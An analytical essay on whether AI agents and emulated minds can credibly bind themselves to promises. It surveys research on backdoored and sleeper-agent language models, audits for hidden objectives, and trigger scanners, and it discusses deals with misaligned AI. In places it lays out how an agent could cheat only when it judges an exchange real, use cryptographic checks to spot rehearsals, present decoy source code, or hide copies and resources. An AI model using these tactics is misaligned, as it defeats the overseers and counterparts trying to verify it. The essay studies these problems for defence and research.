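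To enforce a promise, such a guard must be running when the agent acts and be able to stop it, so inspecting a copy beforehand is not enough. If the agent acts inside a sealed box, the parties could run the guard there too. If it acts on its owner's machine, the other party would have to rely on the owner to run the guard and let it stop the agent.

### What an agent learns from examples

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to mix examples of the bad behaviour into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot give the attacker the advantage that a signature does. Suppose the attacker trained the agent on 5,000 examples, each labelled by whether it contained the trigger, and the agent learned to react only to the trigger. A defender with 5,000 such examples could repeat the training and get an equally good detector.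 If the trigger condition were too hard for the defender to learn, the agent could not have learned it either, and the backdoor would not work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. With a key chosen to make the condition hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The argument doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because the trainer plants them through the random numbers or the weights, not through examples.

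The proof assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, but a real counterpart may not have any if it has never seen an agent cheat. Kaneko treats obtaining these examples as a separate problem, and acknowledges that attackers can make it hard by keeping their triggers rare. Defenders usually get examples by attacking a model themselves or by investigating an incident, but in a one-time deal an incident comes too late to help.

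### Examinations of real language models

The best-known experiment on hidden dispositions in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but would still behave badly when the trigger appeared.

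In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could uncover a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide this. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

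Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a large sample of its training data, in which about 450 of 4.5 million documents were the invented ones. All three succeeded, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of work in total. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. It failed after more than 70 hours, having identified less than 15% of the model's odd behaviours.

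The training data seem to have made the difference. One of the successful teams never looked inside the model. It made the model begin replies with words such as "I should remember not to mention", noticed references to reward models, and was about to search the data for them when another search turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues caution that the task may have been too easy for teams with data, since the documents stated the key facts outright, and that four teams of different sizes are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the result suggests that an agent's owner provides little assurance by only letting others talk to a copy. Emulated minds are harder to check, because they have no training data to search, only whatever records exist of a person's life.

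*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

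It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most useful tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings that the suspect model continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools for looking inside the model helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. One tool, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

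How a model acquired its behaviour mattered more than the choice of tool. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. It helped only a little on models that had learned from demonstrations, and the improvement largely disappeared with the stronger training against confessing.

These rates can give a rough estimate of how much a clean examination should reassure the counterpart. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has a hidden disposition to cheat, and the examination finds 58% of such dispositions without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to 0.084/(0.084 + 0.8), or 9.5%. The counterpart is then about 90% confident in the agent's disposition, less than the 94% it needed for each of the three claims when it stood to lose 10. A larger and newer investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might well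 do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues told the investigator that there was a planted behaviour to find, and several of the behaviours appeared in ordinary replies. A disposition to cheat in one particular situation would be harder to find.

Other recent methods look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on two weaknesses of backdoored language models. They tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so an examiner can get them to reproduce parts of those examples. When a trigger is present, recognisable patterns also appear in a model's outputs and in its attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working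 triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner focuses on fixed phrases, and triggers that depend on context may be harder to reconstruct.

An examiner may learn something useful about a trigger without finding it exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* setup in which the model repeats a hateful sentence if the prompt starts with the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. A counterpart that received such a warning could decline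 the deal. But if the trigger were a random string of 128 bits, the method could not find it this way, because no other prompts would be close to it in meaning.

A counterpart usually knows which action it fears, so it might try to work backwards from the action to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to a model's internal state that would make it perform the known bad action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

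### When the trigger is not being tested

A mind that wants to cheat can do so without a secret string, by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is testing it and cheating when it thinks the exchange is real. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses the example of King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him. The daughters knew he was evaluating them, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped him.

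Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of a similar case, an AI system that has learned to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and not to cooperate when those cues are missing. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because their proofs require a random trigger and nothing makes a real system's cues random. They also doubt that relearning the system's behaviour would be a good defence, since learning produced the problem in the first place. A method that could detect how the system concludes that it is in training would be more promising.

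A counterpart can still gain a lot by making rehearsals more realistic. Suppose an agent cheats whenever an exchange of files looks real to it. It recognises the real exchange 90% of the time, and it mistakes a rehearsal for the real exchange with probability *e*. If it cheats in a rehearsal, the counterpart calls off the deal and the agent's owner gets 0. If it passes all *k* rehearsals, the owner gets 2.9 on average, because the agent then cheats successfully nine times in ten. An honest agent's owner gets 2. The owner therefore gains from cheating, on average, only if 2.9(1 − *e*)ᵏ is greater than 2. This requires *e* to be below 31% with one rehearsal, 3.6% with 10, and 0.37% with 100. These figures assume that the agent's mistakes are independent, and 100 rehearsals are hardly better than one if they all share a flaw that gives them away.

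Some evidence that an exchange is real cannot be faked. If the counterpart has published a cryptographic commitment to its file, the agent can check whether the file it receives matches. A worthless file used in a rehearsal will fail the check, so *e* is zero and no number of rehearsals will expose the agent. A signed confirmation of payment from a bank would serve the same purpose. A dishonest agent can thus work out when it is safe to cheat by using the same cryptography that protects an honest agent from being cheated.

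To remove this cue, the counterpart has to rehearse with the real file. It can use a sealed box that runs a copy of the agent, gives it the real file, reports only whether the copy sent the right file in return, and then deletes everything. If the real exchange takes place in the same kind of box, and the agent starts from the same state as the copy and receives exactly the same input, including any random numbers and the time on the clock, it will do what the copy did. The counterpart then needs to check only one input, so the number of possible triggers does not matter. But this works only if the owner cannot send the agent anything between the rehearsal and the exchange, and if the counterpart already knows what the agent will face. It therefore cannot verify a promise to provide help for the next five years, which depends on situations that do not exist yet.

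Examiners can also try to bypass a mind's judgement of its situation instead of deceiving it. The successful tools in *AuditBench* did this by taking the model out of its usual role. The investigator could ask the model to continue plain text, have it write the user's next message, or dictate the opening words of its reply. A model trained to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in another role. Marks and colleagues warn that dictating the opening words may stop working as models get better at keeping secrets.

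### Promisers who do not know their own dispositions

A mind can pass every test of honesty and still break its promise, because it may not know what it will do. Suppose an agent's owner, like the bank with its loan model, bought it from a supplier that had planted a backdoor. The owner sincerely says that the agent is reliable, and the agent sincerely says that it will send its file. A perfect lie detector would clear them both. Then the supplier, or someone who has bought the trigger from it, sends the trigger to the agent, and the agent cheats.

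Asking an agent about its hidden behaviours sometimes reveals them. The models in *AuditBench* often disclosed theirs until the researchers trained them not to, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that the models were aware of them. But the signature check described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues runs alongside the original network and overrides its output only when it finds a valid signature. The original network plays no part in the check, so questioning it would not reveal the check.

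A sincere promise can be wrong even if nobody has planted a hidden disposition. An em who has never had the chance to make a fortune by breaking her word may be mistaken about what she would do if she got it. Her spur would share the mistake, so asking the spur adds nothing. Tempting the spur would be more informative, as long as the spur believed the temptation was real.

Someone could also alter a mind before its owner copies it. Hanson's ems can be tweaked only in a limited set of ways, but a tweak that made an em slightly more impulsive or more trusting of a certain firm might change how a deal ends. The em would wake with no memory of the change, and every copy made from it afterwards would inherit the change. If a thousand of these copies vouched for one another, their testimony would be little more reliable than one copy's, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

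A deposit does not deter an owner who knows of no reason to expect a breach, but it compensates the counterpart and gives the owner a motive to examine the agent first. This examination is easier if the owner has kept earlier copies of the agent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after additional training, and finds that the changes in behaviour are concentrated in one main direction of the difference, which makes an implanted behaviour easier to isolate. An owner could compare an agent's current state with an older one in the same way, and could let the counterpart do so too. The comparison would miss any alteration made before the oldest saved copy, because both versions would contain it.

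## How can a promise made by a copy bind the original?

A counterpart that has ruled out every hidden disposition may still have examined the wrong mind. In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon describes a simple deception of this kind. An agent writes a short program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, and presents it to the counterpart as its own source code. The counterpart checks the program, finds it trustworthy and cooperates, and then the agent defects.

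Everything the counterpart proved about the program was true, but the agent had shown only that it had a trustworthy program, not that this program would decide what happened to the file. A more thorough proof would not have helped, because it would still have been about a program that did not make that decision.

### The copy that promised nothing

An owner who can copy an agent can get around its promises without a decoy. Suppose the agent also promises never to sell the counterpart's measurements. The owner saves a copy of the agent before the talks begin. The agent passes every examination, receives the measurements and keeps its promise for as long as it runs. The owner then starts the saved copy, gives it the measurements and tells it to find a buyer. This copy never made the promise and can truthfully deny knowing about the agreement.

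The counterpart could insist that the agent promise before making any copies, so that every copy would remember the promise. But the counterpart can't be sure that no older copy exists.

Stiennon thinks an agent could combine secure hardware, secure boot (in which a machine checks each piece of software before starting it), audits of chip factories, and short proofs about the chips' designs to prove that it is the program it shows the other party. But like attestation, these measures cover only the machines that the other party knows about.

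The counterpart might try to leave the agent no spare computing power. Suppose the agent's machines can do 100 units of work per second, and the agreed program needs 30. The counterpart could demand that the machines spend the other 70 on puzzles that are laborious to solve but easy to check. If the answers came too slowly, the counterpart would know that the machines were also doing something else. But this only works if the counterpart knows the agent's total computing power and the agent has no faster way to solve the puzzles. The puzzles also waste computing power, and an agent with no spare capacity is vulnerable if anything goes wrong.

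### Building a new agent together

Two agents that cannot prove what they are could build a new agent that both trust. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

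Later discussions of this idea called the technology it requires secure joint construction. The agents would proceed as follows:

1. They bargain over how the new agent will make decisions.
2. They build it together, each watching to make sure that it follows the agreed procedure.
3. They transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut down.

A simple model shows why this could work. Each agent gives a trusted construction service the text of a program. The service builds one machine for each distinct text, so two agents that submit the same text share one machine. Each agent can then give the machine control of its own file. The agreed program sends both real files if both agents have done so, and otherwise sends a worthless file.

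If both agents hand over control to the machine, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one does, the machine defects for that agent, the other does best to defect too, and both get 0. So neither gains by keeping control. The agents do not have to inspect each other's minds, because the program they both chose holds the files.

The same method can support any agreement that Tennenholtz's programs can. But the model assumes a service that both agents trust. Without one, they have some opportunity to cheat at each step.

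Merging does not stop the agents from bluffing when they bargain, because they have to agree on the terms before the new agent exists.

Either party would gain a great deal by secretly biasing the new agent in its own favour during construction. If the new agent is a short program, each side can read it, convert it to machine code independently and compare the results. If it is a trained network, a trigger for this bias could survive inspection. The parties also need a site that neither has controlled before, components that both can test, and sensors that both trust. If they are far apart, at least one has to rely on instruments it has sent to the site. The proposal assumes that all of this is technically possible, which nobody has shown.

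The agent that transfers its resources first seems to risk losing everything. The parties can avoid this by designing the new agent to carry out the joint plan only if both transfer. If only one does, the new agent uses the resources exactly as that agent would have. In the exchange of files, an agent that transfers alone then gets 0, as it would have without an agreement, and an agent that transfers when the other has done so gets 2 instead of 0.

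However, the new agent must be able to take the old one's place completely. Everyone who obeys the old agent, including subordinates and other copies, must obey the new one, and permissions from outsiders must carry over. For some resources, nobody can verify that the old agent has given them up. An agent that hands over a file, for example, may have kept a copy, which it could not do with a machine or a plot of land.

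The last step raises the identity objection again, because an agent could pretend to shut down or secretly build a second successor. If it has handed over all its resources, a leftover copy can do little harm. But suppose an agent with 100 machines declares 90 and hides 10. It gets most of the benefits of the merger, and its hidden copy can use the other 10 to work against the new agent. The parties therefore have to check for hidden resources. This may be easier than reading a mind when the resources are large data centres, but not when they are money or stolen computing time.

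### Rebuilding each agent from verified code

The agents could also remain separate, without combining their goals. Each rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches, so both know what code the rebuilt agents are running. A rebuilt agent has the same goals as the old one and differs only in having a reliable procedure for binding itself to agreements, which it can use for later agreements too.

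The agents still face the problem of who goes first. A rebuilt agent cannot safely commit to cooperate until it knows the other has been through the same process. It can instead commit to cooperate only if the other agent is rebuilt with a matching commitment. The first agent then risks nothing by being bound, because its commitment has no effect until the other's is in place.

In principle, this achieves the same as a merger, but it is harder to supervise. In a merger, both sides watch a single machine that holds everything, whereas with two rebuilt agents, each side has to verify, possibly from a great distance, that the other's old agent has irrevocably transferred all its resources to the rebuilt one.

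Neither method works as well for opaque minds. The parties could watch a machine load the file of a particular em and confirm that it is the em they examined, but they would learn nothing more about its disposition. An agent based on a neural network could repeat its training under supervision, at great expense, but still nobody would fully understand the resulting network.

### Holding the money instead of the mind

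A deposit avoids these difficulties because losing it depends on the outcome, regardless of which mind caused it. If the counterpart receives a worthless file, the agent's side loses its deposit, whether the examined agent, an older copy or the owner sent the file.

With the payoffs used so far, betraying a cooperator yields 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. If someone can prove a breach with probability *d*, a cheater who put down a deposit of *D* loses *dD* on average. The deposit therefore has to be at least 1/*d*, which is 4 if *d* is 0.25.

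Mistaken verdicts raise the required deposit to 1/(*d* − *f*), where *f* is the probability that an honest agent loses its deposit. With a *d* of 0.25 and an *f* of 0.05, the required deposit is 5, and an honest agent loses 0.25 on average. No deposit can deter cheating if honest agents are as likely as cheats to lose their deposits.

An escrow program needs no deposit when it can hold the things the parties want to exchange. But many promises concern things that no program can hold, and deposits cannot cover all of these. If the agent promises to keep a secret, the counterpart may never find out that the agent has told someone. With a one in a thousand chance of proving a breach, the deposit would have to be 1,000 times what the agent gains from the breach, which may be more than the agent owns. If nobody could ever prove a breach, no deposit would be large enough. Deposits also fail when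 a breach would let the agent seize the deposit or overpower whoever enforces the contract. A promise to give good advice for five years may be impossible to write down precisely enough for anyone to judge whether the agent has kept it.

Automatic contracts are programs that hold assets and carry out their own terms. They can make a deposit or payment conditional on another party's contract. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) calls a commitment absolute if nobody can revoke it and it can depend on the content of other agents' commitments. Two such contracts could each release a file only if the other did the same.

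But this power also lets an agent make threats. In the exchange of files, the first agent to commit could promise to send its real file only if the other sends its own and also pays 1.9. The other agent would be left with 0.1 if it accepted and 0 if it refused, so it would do best to accept. The paper also reports that finding the equilibrium of a game with absolute commitments is, in general, PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size. Parties to a complicated set of contracts may therefore be unable to work out what they are agreeing to.

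### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study ex post verifiable commitments, promises that the other players or an outside observer can check by watching what happens in the game. They consider this verifiability close to necessary for any external enforcement.

In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can send its navy or just announce a claim. If both announce, they share control. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed part, and if both do, they fight. The countries may be unable to agree on a peaceful outcome in advance, because each hopes to be the only one to send its navy.

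They could agree to settle the matter on paper instead. Each privately writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices together. They then carry out an outcome that they have assigned to that pair of choices in advance, using public random numbers where it involves a lottery:

| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
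| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

For example, when only one country writes "navy", a lottery decides which country takes the whole seaway. The winner gets 8 and the loser −1. If the country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of winning, it gets 5 on average and the other gets 2. When both write "navy", they are equally likely to share control or go to war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5 for this case, but their formula gives −4.

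Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. This leaves the countries' incentives unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each country will write down what it would otherwise have done. If so, the agreement leaves neither country worse off, whatever they choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The agreement makes war less likely, though still possible, and improves several of the other outcomes.

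If a navy sails when the lottery did not allow it, everyone can see the breach, whoever gave the order. Enforcing this agreement therefore doesn't require knowing how the countries make decisions. By contrast, earlier schemes for safe Pareto improvements let players send representatives with altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the other side would then need to see how the representative makes decisions, which seems impossible when the decisions happen in people's heads.

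They also examine disarmament, in which players give up certain actions, and commitments that depend on what a player would have done by default. Such commitments work only if the player can prove its default choice, and a mind that can be copied might have an advantage here. Its spur could make the choice in a sealed box, and the original could then commit to act on the result. But the spur's choice would be weak evidence unless the spur believed it was playing the original game, because a spur that knew what its choice was for would have a reason to exaggerate.

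### When every copy pays

Another way to bind an original is to hold all copies of a mind responsible for what any of them does. If one copy broke an agreement, the others could lose their deposits and their reputation, even if the copy that broke it had never heard of the agreement.

Suppose a mind has 1,000 copies, and nobody will deal with any of them after a proven breach. If each copy would lose future deals worth 0.05, they would lose 50 in total. If a breach gains 1 and has a 25% chance of being proven, the copies lose 12.5 on average. But the copy that cheats bears only a thousandth of this loss, 0.0125. It would still cheat if it cared only about itself, but not if it cared equally about all the copies.

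In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour minds of the second kind. He expects groups of related emulations to form "superorganisms", whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The group could test copies of one member in staged situations, examine their software, and make any number of more copies with the same motives. To keep experience from changing those motives, each copy would accept deletion after a short time, and a fresh one would replace it.

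Shulman's argument suggests when shared liability would work well, though he does not discuss legal liability himself. It would deter the members of a superorganism much more than copies that had lived apart for years and become rivals. It would also need reliable records of who descends from whom, or an owner could alter a copy slightly and present it as a new mind. Shared liability would also make theft more dangerous, because an enemy with a stolen copy could break agreements to ruin all the other copies.

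Superorganisms could also enforce agreements with each other. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different mind, that want to restrict a dangerous technology. They form inspection teams with members from both sides and run the teams inside an open-source program that prevents tampering. All members see the same sensor data, and each has an independent way to alert the world to a breach. Their messages are public, and are kept short to prevent codes. The teams regularly return to an earlier saved state, so a country can admit them without fearing that they will use what they learn to attack it.

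Here, the copies watch what their originals do instead of making promises for them, which makes it more likely that someone will prove a breach. If a team of these inspectors raised this probability from 25% to 95%, the deposit in the exchange of files could fall from 4 to about 1.05. But the team has to run on somebody's hardware, and a host that could rewind the inspectors or show them false sensor data could make them useless.

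A mind may also change after making a promise. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that an agent with an unreadable mind might rewrite itself to become easier to verify. It could later use the same ability to remove its commitment, unless something outside its control prevented this. Shulman argues that competition may push even honest minds to change. If some alterations make emulations more productive but risk changing their values, those that refuse may be unable to compete. Replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state avoids this drift, but the mind then never learns anything new. For a long-term promise, a deposit held by someone else may be safer than relying on the mind to stay the same.

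### A deal with one instance of a language model

Some AI safety researchers propose making deals with misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A developer might offer money or computing power to a model that reveals its own attempts at sabotage. But the developer may be running thousands of instances of the model at once, each with the same weights and in a separate conversation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal with one chat instance, persona or account may not bind any of the others.

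In an agreement with a language model, it is unclear who the other party is. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* lists three candidates for what counts as an individual: a model's weights, one instance with its prompt, or a larger system made up of many instances. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partially misaligned AIs, adds that a language model may be better described as something that can run many personas than as an agent with stable preferences. When an emulation's spur ends, the original at least carries on. When a conversation with a language model ends, all that remains may be other instances that have not read it.

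Somebody therefore has to tell the other instances about the deal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that the instance write a summary of what it agreed, which the developer would put at the start of later prompts. Redwood Research thinks that training the model on documents about the negotiation is probably the best option in practice. Either way, the other instances learn of the promise through the developer. An instance that reads the summary may not regard itself as bound by what another instance agreed to. It may also suspect that the summary is false, because developers often test models in invented situations.

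How much this matters depends on what the developer wants. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives rough estimates:

| What the developer wants | Who has to comply | Estimated value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is misaligned | One instance, in one conversation | Medium |
| Useful work | Potentially many instances, in many contexts | Medium to high |
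| A promise not to seize power | Nearly all instances in high-stakes situations, for a fairly long time | Low to medium |

The last promise is the hardest to rely on because one breach can defeat its purpose. Suppose instances face 1,000 opportunities to do serious damage and keep the agreement 99.9% of the time. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them breaks it is 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, they could break it no more than about once in 20,000 opportunities. But instances share their weights, so their choices may not be independent. They might all keep the agreement, or all break it when they encounter the same trigger.

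The available evidence concerns single conversations. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic, who gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let the model take its objections to Fish. The result suggests that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but not that other instances will honour a deal that one instance has accepted.

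Redwood Research's proposal relies less on the instances' loyalty to one another. The developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, since a model is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract itself. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better methods existed for checking what the model had done. Investigators could then check stored records for sabotage by any instance, and the foundation would pay only if the model had kept the agreement.

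The deferred payment works like a deposit, except that the model also has to trust that it will receive the money. Suppose a breach is worth 1 to the model, investigators detect it with probability *d*, and the model thinks it will receive an earned payment with probability *t*. The payment must be at least 1/(*dt*). If delaying the investigation raises *d* from 0.25 to 0.9, the minimum payment for a model that fully trusts the developer falls from 4 to about 1.1. At the higher detection rate, a model that thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid needs about 2.2. A model that strongly prefers to have resources now would need more, and one that cares only about its current conversation might not respond at all.

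Forethought suggests that developers save the weights of every model they deploy, as well as the prompt and context whenever they deceive a model in an experiment. They could then compensate the system in the state in which it made its decision, rather than another instance with no connection to the deal.

Developers can also choose deals that don't require one instance to bind another. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. If an instance points to a backdoor in code that the model wrote earlier, the developer can test the code and pay at once, so no other instance has to keep a promise.
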